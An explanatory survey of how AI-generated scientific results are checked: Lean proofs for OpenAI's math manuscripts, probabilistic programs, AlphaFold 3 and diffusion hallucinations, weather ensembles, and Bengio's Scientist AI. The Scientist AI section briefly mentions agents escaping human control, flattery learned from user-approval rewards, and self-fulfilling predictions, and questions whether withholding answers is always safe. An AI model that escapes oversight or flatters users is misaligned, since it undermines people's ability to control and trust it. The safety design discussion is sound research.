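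About 42% of the 372 main results (roughly 156) came with a complete Lean proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more proofs as it obtained them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company warned that some of the other results could contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data, not finished papers.

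The first errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

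The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate because nobody had checked most of the others. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. At the end of November, Infobae still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42% and the number of withdrawals at three.

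Manuscripts without Lean proofs are slow to check by hand. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

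Readers of those manuscripts don't need to check the proof, but they do need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had confirmed this for the manuscripts as of 10 October. The amount of work it takes varies widely. One of the most striking results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. Outsiders have also rerun the proof check.

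Manuscripts can also depend on one another. A paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. In October, one mistake led to the withdrawal of three papers linked in this way. Lean prevents this if every proof in the chain is formal, because its kernel does not accept a theorem as proved when something it depends on is missing.

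A Lean proof also does not show whether a result is new or whose ideas it uses. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, each with a formal proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A system that produced only verified theorems could therefore still mislead readers about where the ideas came from.

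### Programs that compute a probability

A claim such as "this compound kills bacteria" cannot be proved from axioms. The closest equivalent to a proof is a calculation with its assumptions written down. The assumptions can be written as a probabilistic program, which describes how the data could have come about, including the role of chance. A language model can write the program, and an inference engine then calculates what the observed data imply.

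Suppose a laboratory screens a large collection of compounds, and one of them tests positive twice. A language model might write this program:

1. Make the compound active with probability 0.01.

2. Run two tests. Each is positive with probability 0.95 if the compound is active, and 0.05 if it is not.

3. Keep only the cases in which both tests are positive, and report how often the compound is active.

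The engine can apply Bayes' rule directly:

P(active | two positives) = 0.01 · 0.95² / (0.01 · 0.95² + 0.99 · 0.05²) ≈ 0.785

It could also run the program a million times. About 9,025 active compounds and 2,475 inactive ones would test positive twice, which gives the same 78.5%, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. Larger programs usually need this kind of sampling, so their answers are approximate, but more computation can reduce the error.

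The program assumes that the two tests fail independently. But some compounds glow under the light the test uses and produce a false positive every time. If all false positives arise this way, an inactive compound passes both tests with probability 0.05, not 0.0025, and the answer falls to about 15%. Both calculations are correct, but the inference engine cannot determine which one applies.

This approach still has an advantage over asking a language model for a probability, because people can inspect the assumptions behind the result. A chemist can read the program, find the line that treats the tests as independent, and change it. The laboratory can also test that assumption, for example by repeating the screen on compounds known to be inactive.

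*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Given a short description of a sports event, a language model retrieves relevant background knowledge and writes a probabilistic program for that event. An inference engine then uses the program to answer questions, such as how strong an athlete is likely to be. The system's answers matched people's judgements better than those of the same language model working alone, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Because the study was about how people think, it compared the answers with human judgements rather than with the truth. The results show that a language model can write usable programs for unfamiliar situations, but they don't establish that the conclusions would be reliable in science.

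The Kosmos reports give more direct evidence about conclusions that rest on computation, though Kosmos usually runs ordinary data analysis rather than probabilistic programs. About one in seven of its data-analysis statements failed the experts' check, even though they were based on working code. Running a program shows what it computes, but someone still has to judge whether the analysis was the right one and whether the statement describes the result fairly.

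### How much of science fits

Formal proof covers mathematics, much of theoretical computer science, and the mathematical parts of other sciences. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) verifies a standard way of building approximate solutions for two-dimensional fluid flow. It cites other Lean projects on equations that physicists use for plasmas. Results like these establish what follows if a fluid obeys the equations, but it takes an experiment to show whether water in a pipe obeys them closely enough.

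Probabilistic programs and simulations can check a wider range of claims, because they can include measurements and chance. They work best where scientists understand how the data arose, as in a randomised trial, a genetic cross or a particle detector. They are less useful when the main uncertainty is which causes to include. In the velarin example, a program could calculate the drug's concentration in the blood, but even a precise-looking answer would leave out any effect on the blood vessels that the program's author had not thought of.

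In the Kosmos sample, a rough guide to one kind of scientific writing, just over half of the statements reported data analysis, which someone could in principle rerun. Checking the literature statements requires searching documents. Formalizing the synthesis statements would require stating every assumption that connects a published finding to the new data. Few scientific papers state them all, so a model that translated the papers into formal language would have to supply many of the assumptions itself.

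## Scientific models that predict quantities instead of writing text

Many successful AI systems in science do not write text. AlphaFold 3 predicts the positions of atoms, and weather models predict temperatures, winds and pressures on a grid. These systems cannot invent references, but they can produce detailed, plausible results that have no basis. For example, AlphaFold 3 can predict an ordered structure for part of a protein that has no fixed shape.

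### Building a structure from noise

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules fit together. It builds each structure by diffusion, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It starts from atoms in random positions, whereas diffusion language models usually start from masked words.

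During training, a program takes a structure from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, and shifts every atom by a random amount. The network learns to predict the original coordinates from the shifted ones and information about the molecules. It learns local chemistry, such as the angles between bonds, from small shifts, and the overall arrangement from large ones.

AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure by starting with random positions and removing the noise step by step. Different starts can give different structures, so Abramson and colleagues usually generated 25 candidates and kept the one with the highest confidence. On PoseBusters, a test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the molecules within two ångströms of their true position. The best earlier method that was not given the binding site placed 38% that accurately.

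### Order where a protein has none

Some regions of proteins are disordered, which means they keep changing shape. AlphaFold 2 drew these regions as long, loose ribbons that are easy to recognise. The new model, which uses diffusion, tended to fold them into compact, realistic shapes. Samples from a diffusion model have sharp local detail even when the predicted atom positions are uncertain, so this detail does not show that a structure is reliable. Gaps in the training data probably contributed to the compact predictions, because experiments often cannot locate the atoms in a disordered region and published structures therefore omit them.

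Abramson and colleagues responded by adding structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. These structures usually show disordered regions as extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to predict them the same way. They also changed the ranking of candidate structures to favour those with more surface exposed to water. These changes greatly reduced the invented folds but did not eliminate them.

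The loops are a convention that a biologist can read as "no fixed structure", and they are not the true shapes of those regions either. The remedy therefore resembles training a language model to write "I don't know".

### Values that fall between the right answers

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) used a simple case to show how a diffusion model can generate data unlike its training data. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it practically never occurs in the training data. Yet when they drew 100 million samples from the model, some fell between the clusters.

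A diffusion model learns a quantity called the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability:

s(x) = d/dx ln p(x)

The score gives the direction in which to move a noisy value to make it more probable. With almost no noise left, the true score at 1.45 is (1 − 1.45)/0.05², or −180, which pulls the value down towards 1, while at 1.55 it is +180, which pulls it up towards 2. A neural network has difficulty learning such a sudden jump and produces a gentler slope instead, so the pull around 1.5 is too weak and some samples stay there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the true one, no samples fell between the clusters, which is strong evidence for this explanation.

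This effect is called mode interpolation, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. It became rarer with more training data, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 left fewer samples between it and its neighbour. A similar model trained on pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon produced some pictures with two squares. Another, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced hands with extra fingers. The explanation is less certain for photographs, because nobody knows their true score. AlphaFold 3's invented folds may have a different cause, since they look like real folds rather than mixtures of them.

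Later work supports the view that smoothing contributes to invented values. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that smoothing the learned score by penalising large network weights increased the number of invented values. According to *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026), adding random noise while generating a sample can move it out of the region between two modes, where a deterministic method would leave it.

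*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows that smoothing can also be useful, because it can lead a model to generate new points between its training examples. Those points are valid if the true data lie along a continuous line, but they are errors if the data form separate clusters. Removing all smoothing could therefore suppress new results along with false ones, much as repeating facts in a language model's training might suppress discoveries.

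A diffusion model predicts the final result at every step, and for the invented numbers this prediction kept changing near the end. Aithal and colleagues removed 95% of the invented numbers and kept 98% of the valid ones by setting a limit on this variation. On 128 hand images that they had labelled, the same method removed 80% of the faulty hands and kept 81% of the normal ones. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a measure based on the geometry of each sample works at least as well.

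### What AlphaFold's confidence scores reveal

AlphaFold 3 gives every atom a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the predicted distances from that atom to its neighbours match those in the real structure. Averaging the scores of the atoms in an amino acid, or residue, gives a score for that residue. A residue score above 70 generally means that the protein's backbone is correct at that point, and a score above 90 means that the prediction is probably very accurate. A separate score estimates the error in the relative position of each pair of residues, because the model can predict two parts of a protein correctly but arrange them wrongly.

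To train these scores, the program generates complete structures and compares them with the known ones. Abramson and colleagues found that invented folds usually had very low confidence, so users can often spot them by checking the scores. Other errors violate simple rules of chemistry. In the PoseBusters test, 4.4% of predictions gave a molecule the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one, even though the ranking penalised such errors.

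*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) compares confidence with accuracy, measured against experimental structures, for 100 proteins unlike those in the training data. The correlation between AlphaFold 3's overall confidence and its accuracy was 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes. But when the model produced five candidate structures for one protein, the one with the highest confidence was the most accurate only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. A wrong choice was only slightly less accurate on average, by about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Confidence is therefore more useful for judging which proteins' predictions to trust than for choosing among candidates for one protein.

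They also found that confidence was higher when the training data contained a protein of similar shape. They take this as a sign that the score measures familiarity more than quality. But predictions for familiar shapes may well be more accurate, in which case a good confidence score would also rise with familiarity.

### Proteins altered to break the prediction

A model that had learned the physics of binding should change its prediction when a protein's binding site is destroyed. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. They used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed the 11 residues that touch the ATP.

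When the team replaced all 11 amino acids with glycine, the smallest amino acid, all four models left the ATP in place. This may not be an error, since a physics simulation gave the ATP a 42% chance of staying bound, compared with 61% in the natural protein. When the team instead filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid, the simulated chance fell to zero, but two of the models still put the ATP entirely inside the pocket. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

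The team then made the same kinds of changes to 285 protein complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each kind of change, more than half of the small molecules that the model had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Even among complexes with confidence scores above 80, the molecule was in its original position in 78% of cases before the changes and in 42% to 52% after them. The simulations did not cover these complexes, so the number of wrong predictions is unknown.

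Feldman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions likely to disrupt the fold. When 40% were replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory to check their folds, though it would be surprising if so many stayed the same. Another 15 proteins provide better evidence, because experiments have shown that they can switch to a different fold. The team altered the regions known to cause the switch, but AlphaFold 3's predictions hardly changed.

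Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because much of the network's input stays the same. The program searches databases for related proteins before predicting a structure, and it probably finds the same relatives after the changes. ESMFold, which uses a language model of protein sequences and does not search for relatives, changed its predictions sooner in Feldman and colleagues' tests. But a changed prediction is not necessarily correct, and ESMFold is less accurate on natural proteins.

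An error rate measured on natural proteins may therefore greatly underestimate the error rate on engineered ones. Language models have the same problem on new topics, and predicting coordinates instead of text does not remove it.

### Many forecasts of the same weather

Weather models can be tested on a new case every day by comparing their forecasts with the weather that follows. Small uncertainties about today's atmosphere can grow into large ones within days, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, and estimate probabilities from the variation among them.

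Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) describe Google DeepMind's model in *GenCast*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature* in December 2024. GenCast learned from 40 years of weather records and makes an ensemble as follows:

1. The program takes the state of the atmosphere now and 12 hours ago, with small changes that reflect uncertainty about present conditions.

2. It fills a future weather map with random noise, and the network refines this in several steps into a possible state 12 hours ahead.

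3. It uses the new state as input and repeats the process until it has a 15-day forecast.

4. It starts again with different noise. After 50 runs, if 10 forecasts bring a typhoon over a city, the estimated probability is 20%.

GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, produces a single forecast and was trained to minimise squared error. This training favours the average of the possible outcomes, which may not resemble any of them. For example, if a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, the average is no wind. GraphCast's forecasts therefore look blurred and underestimate wind speed, while each GenCast forecast looks like real weather.

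### Comparing an ensemble with what happened

The standard measure of a probability forecast for a quantity is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It extends the Brier score from yes-or-no outcomes to numbers. For an ensemble with members x_i and an observed value y, it is:

CRPS = average of |x_i − y| − ½ · average of |x_i − x_j|

The second average covers all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better. Suppose four forecasts give 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C. If the temperature is 21 °C, they miss by 2 degrees on average, and the second term is 1.25, so the score is 0.75. Four forecasts of exactly 21 °C would score 0. But if the temperature is 27 °C, the varied forecasts score 4.75 and the identical ones score 6. Over many days, forecasting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, so an ensemble can't improve its expected score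 by having its members agree more closely than those probabilities justify.

Forecasters also compare an ensemble's spread, the typical distance of its members from their average, with the typical error of that average. The ratio of spread to error should be about 1, and a lower ratio means the ensemble is overconfident. Another check is to sort the forecasts and see where the real value falls among them. With 50 forecasts there are 51 possible positions, and the real value should fall in each equally often. It should therefore be above or below all 50 only about 4% of the time (2/51).

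GenCast's ratios were usually close to 1. Its CRPS for 2019 was significantly better than that of the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. These tests compared forecasts with a reconstruction of the atmosphere that combines observations with a physics model, rather than with raw measurements. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they did not trust the reconstructed rainfall.

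### GenCast's successors

DeepMind's next model, FGN, dropped diffusion. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes how it feeds 32 random numbers into the network and produces each step of a forecast in a single pass. Training directly minimises the CRPS, the same measure that forecasters use to judge the result. In tests on 2023 weather, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and made a forecast eight times faster. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones about as well three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead.

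Training on the CRPS at each location may not teach a model how the weather in different places is related. Suppose a storm will hit both of two neighbouring towns or neither, with equal probability. A model could correctly give each town a 50% chance and still produce many forecasts in which only one is hit. FGN largely avoids this, probably because the same 32 numbers affect the whole map. Its forecasts of regional averages were also 8.7% better than GenCast's. But some humidity maps had a faint honeycomb pattern from the network's internal grid, and one trained version produced unstable forecasts and had to be replaced.

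Systems of this kind are now in daily use. ECMWF's own model, AIFS ENS, began producing 51 forecasts at a time on 1 July 2025, alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025, *ECMWF's ensemble AI forecasts become operational*). Its training also uses the CRPS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS-CRPS* that the method beat the physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times. ECMWF's newsletter reports gains of up to 20% for measures such as surface temperature, though AIFS ENS uses a coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart. A second version, which adds ocean waves and more land and stratosphere variables, went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF plans a third for the last quarter of 2026.

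### Why these errors are easier to measure

Scientific models that predict quantities differ from language models much more in their output and the feedback on it than in their network architecture. GenCast and AIFS ENS both use transformers to process weather data, and AlphaFold 3 also relies on attention.

Each step of an FGN forecast contains about 87 million numbers, each with a fixed place, time and unit. A program can subtract the observed value from each number without splitting text into claims or interpreting sentences. The model must also predict values for every point on the map, so it cannot improve its score by leaving out the difficult ones.

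Weather forecasters predict the same quantities every day and can check each prediction within 15 days, so thousands of past forecasts can show whether their probabilities are calibrated. This evidence is weaker than the number of forecast values suggests, because neighbouring places and successive days have similar weather. If the probabilities are calibrated, users can choose their own threshold for acting. For example, if preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 5%, which means at least three of 50 forecasts predict a heatwave. Very rare events remain hard to check because even decades of records contain few of them.

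Protein structure predictions can be tested in a similar way, but less often. In the CASP competition, teams predict structures that experimenters have not yet released. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* credits such tests with helping to establish AlphaFold 2. It also notes that studies of known structures had suggested AlphaFold 2's structures were worse than experimental ones for predicting how drugs bind, but researchers searching for new binding molecules had about equal success with both.

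Random samples alone do not give reliable probabilities. Abramson and colleagues warn that repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 do not reproduce the range of shapes a molecule takes in solution. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when it binds certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. Weather records show many different outcomes from similar starting conditions, while the Protein Data Bank mostly contains static structures.

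### What numbers leave out

A model that forecasts extreme heat does not explain what caused it, and one that predicts where a drug binds does not explain why it binds there. This matters because, as the altered proteins show, a model can put a molecule in the right place for reasons that have little to do with the forces holding it there. A written explanation could also be wrong, but a chemist could examine its steps.

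These systems also predict only the quantities their designers chose. A weather model estimates the temperature at a particular place and time, but a user can't ask it which measurement would most improve the forecast, or whether a new theory of cloud formation is plausible. Open questions like these have no fixed set of possible answers for a program to score.

These models are even less able to support claims that connect several fields. AlphaFold 3 could predict how the hypothetical drug velarin binds to a protein, but not whether velarin lowers blood pressure in people with kidney disease. A person or a language model would have to combine the predicted structure with other evidence, and AlphaFold 3's confidence scores for atom positions would not apply to their conclusion.

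## The Scientist AI proposal for estimating whether statements are true

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, leads the design of Scientist AI. Like GenCast, it would output numbers instead of text, but users could ask it about any statement that is either true or false. Each number would be the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

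Such a system could express ignorance without inventing anything. If its training data does not include a person's birthday, it should give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound applies to models that generate statements, so it does not limit a system that only scores them. The hard part is scoring statements correctly when there is no record of whether they are true.

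### Theories and an inference machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues introduced the Scientist AI design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They proposed it mainly for safety, because they fear that AI agents with their own goals could escape human control. The system consists of a world model, which generates causal theories that would explain the observed data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

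Bayes' rule gives each theory T a weight:

P(T | data) ∝ P(T) · P(data | T)

The first factor, the prior, falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The second factor measures how well the theory predicts the data. If each extra bit halves the prior, and two theories predict the data equally well, the one that is 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times as much weight.

To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine averages over the theories:

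P(Y | X) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | data)

Suppose two theories about the hypothetical drug velarin each have a weight of 0.5. One gives a 90% chance that velarin lowers blood pressure in people with kidney disease, and the other gives 20%. The weighted average is 55%. An ordinary network could learn only the first theory and output 90%, because ordinary training doesn't reward keeping a second explanation that fits the data equally well.

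The 2025 paper argues that learning theories takes much less data than learning answers. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo improved by training on games generated from those rules. A world model could likewise generate unlimited artificial examples for the inference machine, so only computing power would limit its training. However, these examples contain no new observations, so if the theories are wrong, the inference machine will still learn to work out their consequences.

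### Sampling theories in proportion to their weight

Nobody can list every possible theory, so the system has to estimate the average from a sample. Older methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, usually move from one theory to a similar one, so they can take a very long time to get from one good theory to another that is quite different.

The 2025 paper suggests generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, instead. A GFlowNet is trained to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. For theories, the reward is P(T) · P(data | T), which a program can calculate or estimate for one theory without adding up all the others. If there were only three theories, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would generate them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the reward could generate the first theory every time.

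A GFlowNet can still miss good theories, because it learns only from the ones it tries. The paper compares this to searching for mountains with only an altimeter, where the searcher may find several peaks and never learn about a higher one. If the network misses a good theory, it will give the others too much weight. One remedy is to supply every theory that scientists have already proposed, but this won't help with theories that nobody has thought of.

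By early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised problems with short theories, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. According to the paper, nobody had yet shown how to scale them up.

### What changed in 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, version dated 14 July) gives a mathematical form to the design that the 2025 paper described without equations. A single network, the Predictor, now estimates all the probabilities. A second component, the Explainer, proposes individual statements that might help to answer a question. The definition of the right answer still includes complete causal theories, but the design no longer has a separate world model that generates them.

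The new version can also use any training objective that reaches its minimum only when the Predictor gives the right probabilities, so it does not depend on GFlowNets. The 2025 paper distinguished between a claim and its truth, and the 2026 design turns this distinction into a rule for rewriting all the training data.

### Recording who said what

Contextualisation rewrites a claim in the training data as a record that a source made the claim. If a journal article states that velarin lowers blood pressure, the training record becomes "This article, published in this journal in 2024, stated that velarin lowers blood pressure." The record is true even if velarin has no effect on blood pressure. The truth of the claim becomes a hidden variable, which the Predictor has to infer from the records.

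A second kind of record states facts directly. Bengio and colleagues reserve this form for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements, such as theorems that a proof checker has accepted. They record everything else as something that somebody said, including greetings and preferences, which are neither true nor false. For example, "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said "Hello!"

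The boundary between claims and facts is not always clear under these rules. Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as claims, but they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as another. Scientists drew both conclusions from many measurements, so somebody has to decide when a theory is well enough established to count as fact.

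Such decisions matter if a velarin trial contains made-up data. If the system stores the trial's blood pressure readings as measurements, the Predictor will treat them as certain. If it stores them as readings that the trial reported, fraud remains a possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues recommend the cautious choice and suggest checks on data quality, but they give requirements for contextualisation and no algorithm. A program would have to apply those requirements to an entire training corpus, and the paper doesn't establish how often the program would make mistakes.

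### How much two papers should count

Suppose the probability that velarin lowers blood pressure in people with kidney disease is 0.1 before anyone publishes on the question. A paper then says that it does. Papers like this make the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, perhaps because journals prefer positive results. Bayes' rule gives:

P(true | one paper) = 0.1 · 0.8 / (0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.4) ≈ 0.18

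A second, independent paper raises the probability further:

P(true | two papers) = 0.1 · 0.8² / (0.1 · 0.8² + 0.9 · 0.4²) ≈ 0.31

If the second paper only copied the first, it would have made the claim whether or not velarin works, so the probability stays at 0.18. Ten independent papers would raise the probability to 0.99, but if nine of the ten were copies of the first, it would still be 0.18.

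Readers often don't know whether one paper copied another. Suppose the chance of copying was 50% before the papers appeared. Their agreement raises that chance to about 68%, because a copy always agrees with the original. The probability that the claim is true is 0.18 if one paper copied the other and 0.31 if neither did, so the overall probability is 0.68 · 0.18 + 0.32 · 0.31, or about 0.22.

A language model trained on the same papers instead learns to estimate the probability of the next piece of text. After two independent papers have made the claim, the probability that a third would make it is 0.31 · 0.8 + 0.69 · 0.4, or about 0.52. A model that perfectly predicted the text of papers would therefore repeat the claim more often than not, even though the claim is probably false.

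The results depend heavily on the prior. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, two independent papers would raise the probability to only 0.04. The system would also have to learn how reliable each source is, which is why every record includes the source, place and date of the claim.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor, Q, takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is the posterior:

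P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the set of n contextualised records, and P_0 is the prior, which favours short theories. Training minimises an objective J(Q), which must be zero when Q matches P_n on every question and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this requirement without giving a formula for J.

Nobody knows P_n, so training cannot compare Q with it directly, but training can penalise probabilities that conflict with each other or with the records. Suppose Q gives the velarin claim a probability of 0.1 before the first paper and 0.5 after it. Suppose Q also gives the paper a probability of 0.8 of making the claim if the claim is true, and 0.4 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the paper should then be about 0.18, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

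RLCR, which trains language models to state their confidence, has no such check, so the models' confidences in mutually exclusive answers can add up to more than 100%. But false beliefs can also be consistent with each other, so the probabilities must explain the records as well.

The Explainer helps when a direct answer from Q would be unreliable. In the velarin example, it could work as follows:

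1. The Explainer proposes a hidden statement, such as "The second paper took its claim from the first."

2. Q gives this statement a probability of 0.68. The program draws a random truth value, so that the statement counts as true in 68% of samples.

3. Q estimates the probability of the velarin claim in each case, which is 0.18 if the second paper is a copy and 0.31 if it isn't.

4. The program averages many samples and returns about 0.22. It can also show the user the hidden statements that it considered.

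This resembles the written reasoning of a language model, except that Q gives each step a probability. But if the Explainer never generates the statement that one paper copied the other, the answer will be 0.31 no matter how many samples the program takes. The laboratory program that left out glowing compounds had the same weakness. A user who reads the hidden statements may at least notice what is missing.

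In training, the Explainer must also include the claim itself among its hidden statements whenever a record reports a claim. The Predictor therefore must assign a probability to a claim such as "velarin lowers blood pressure", even if every record on the subject only reports what somebody said.

### Releasing or withholding an answer

A layer of ordinary code, called the Scaffold, controls whether the user sees the answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability, p, of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is not. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold, α, the system returns "noprediction".

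In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the Scaffold withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

The system withholds an answer when it could be dangerous, and expresses doubt about the answer through the probability it assigns. Bengio and colleagues also recommend withholding answers when Q may be a poor approximation of P_n. They assume that withholding is safe, which may not be true when a doctor has to treat a patient that night. The Predictor produces both the answer and the harm estimate used to check it, so one mistake could affect both.

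Under a rule called consequence invariance, training cannot reward or select a Predictor because of what happens after people receive its answers. Suppose a system predicts that a drug trial will fail, and investors then withdraw, so the trial fails for lack of money. Rewarding the system for being right could teach it to make self-fulfilling predictions. Under the rule, each round of training uses a fixed set of records, and later events can enter only as new records for a future round. The rule also excludes rewards for answers that users like, because such rewards can teach language models to flatter users.

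A separate theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose coordinated errors would cause serious harm. The bound is the largest share of such Predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that this product should be small, but they cannot calculate either factor. The theorem does not limit ordinary factual errors.

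### The argument for accuracy

Ordinary training text contains contradictory claims, but contextualised records of those claims can all be true, because a record is true if someone made the claim, whether or not the claim is correct. The posterior given these records is therefore a definite target, provided that contextualisation has worked.

The next step is to find the theories that best explain the records. If hundreds of papers in different languages report that a compound has some property, a theory in which the compound has that property can explain them all, while a theory that treats each statement as a separate event needs an explanation for each, which makes it longer. The prior favours short theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect those that include facts about the world to dominate the posterior.

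They then assume that Q gets closer to P_n as training continues, and prove a result about confident falsehoods. For a chosen margin ρ, a failure is a question on which either:

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2, although P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2, although P_n(y | x) > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. According to the result, the share of users' questions it fails on approaches zero with enough computation.

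In every failure, Q differs from P_n by more than ρ/2, which is 0.05 here. Under the convergence assumption, δ_t approaches zero as training continues, and so does the share of questions where the difference is larger than δ_t. Once δ_t is below 0.05, every failure is one of these questions, so the share of failures also approaches zero.

The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption. It does not estimate how much computation would be enough, and nobody has shown that a real network would converge in this way. It also concerns the average question, so the Predictor can remain overconfident on rare ones, which are often the questions that matter most to researchers. Bengio and colleagues compare this to an established theory that fails when a new experiment tests it under unfamiliar conditions.

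The result also measures falsehood against P_n rather than the facts. Suppose ten papers on velarin appear independent but all rely on the same invented data, and nothing in the records reveals this. If P_n treats the papers as independent, it will give the claim that velarin works a probability of 0.99. A Predictor that also gives 0.99 matches its target exactly, even if velarin has no effect.

If someone could measure how close Q is to P_n, users could allow for the error. For example, if Q is within two percentage points of P_n, a user who wants a posterior above 95% would accept only answers for which Q is above 97%. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work.

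### Assumptions about the world and the data

The accuracy argument needs several other assumptions:

- The range of possible theories must include a correct one. Bengio and colleagues defend this by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code.
- The records must eventually reveal as much about the correct theory as observations could, and nobody may have selected them to mislead the system.
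- The future must follow the same causal laws as the past.
- Factual phrasing must keep its meaning in fields where nearly all the records are claims.

The last assumption is especially important for scientific use. In many fields, the Predictor's data would contain few measurements and many statements by people. It might then learn to treat "velarin lowers blood pressure" as if it meant "experts believe that velarin lowers blood pressure", since either would explain why papers say that it does. If it did, its answers would measure only opinion, even though they would look like estimates of the truth.

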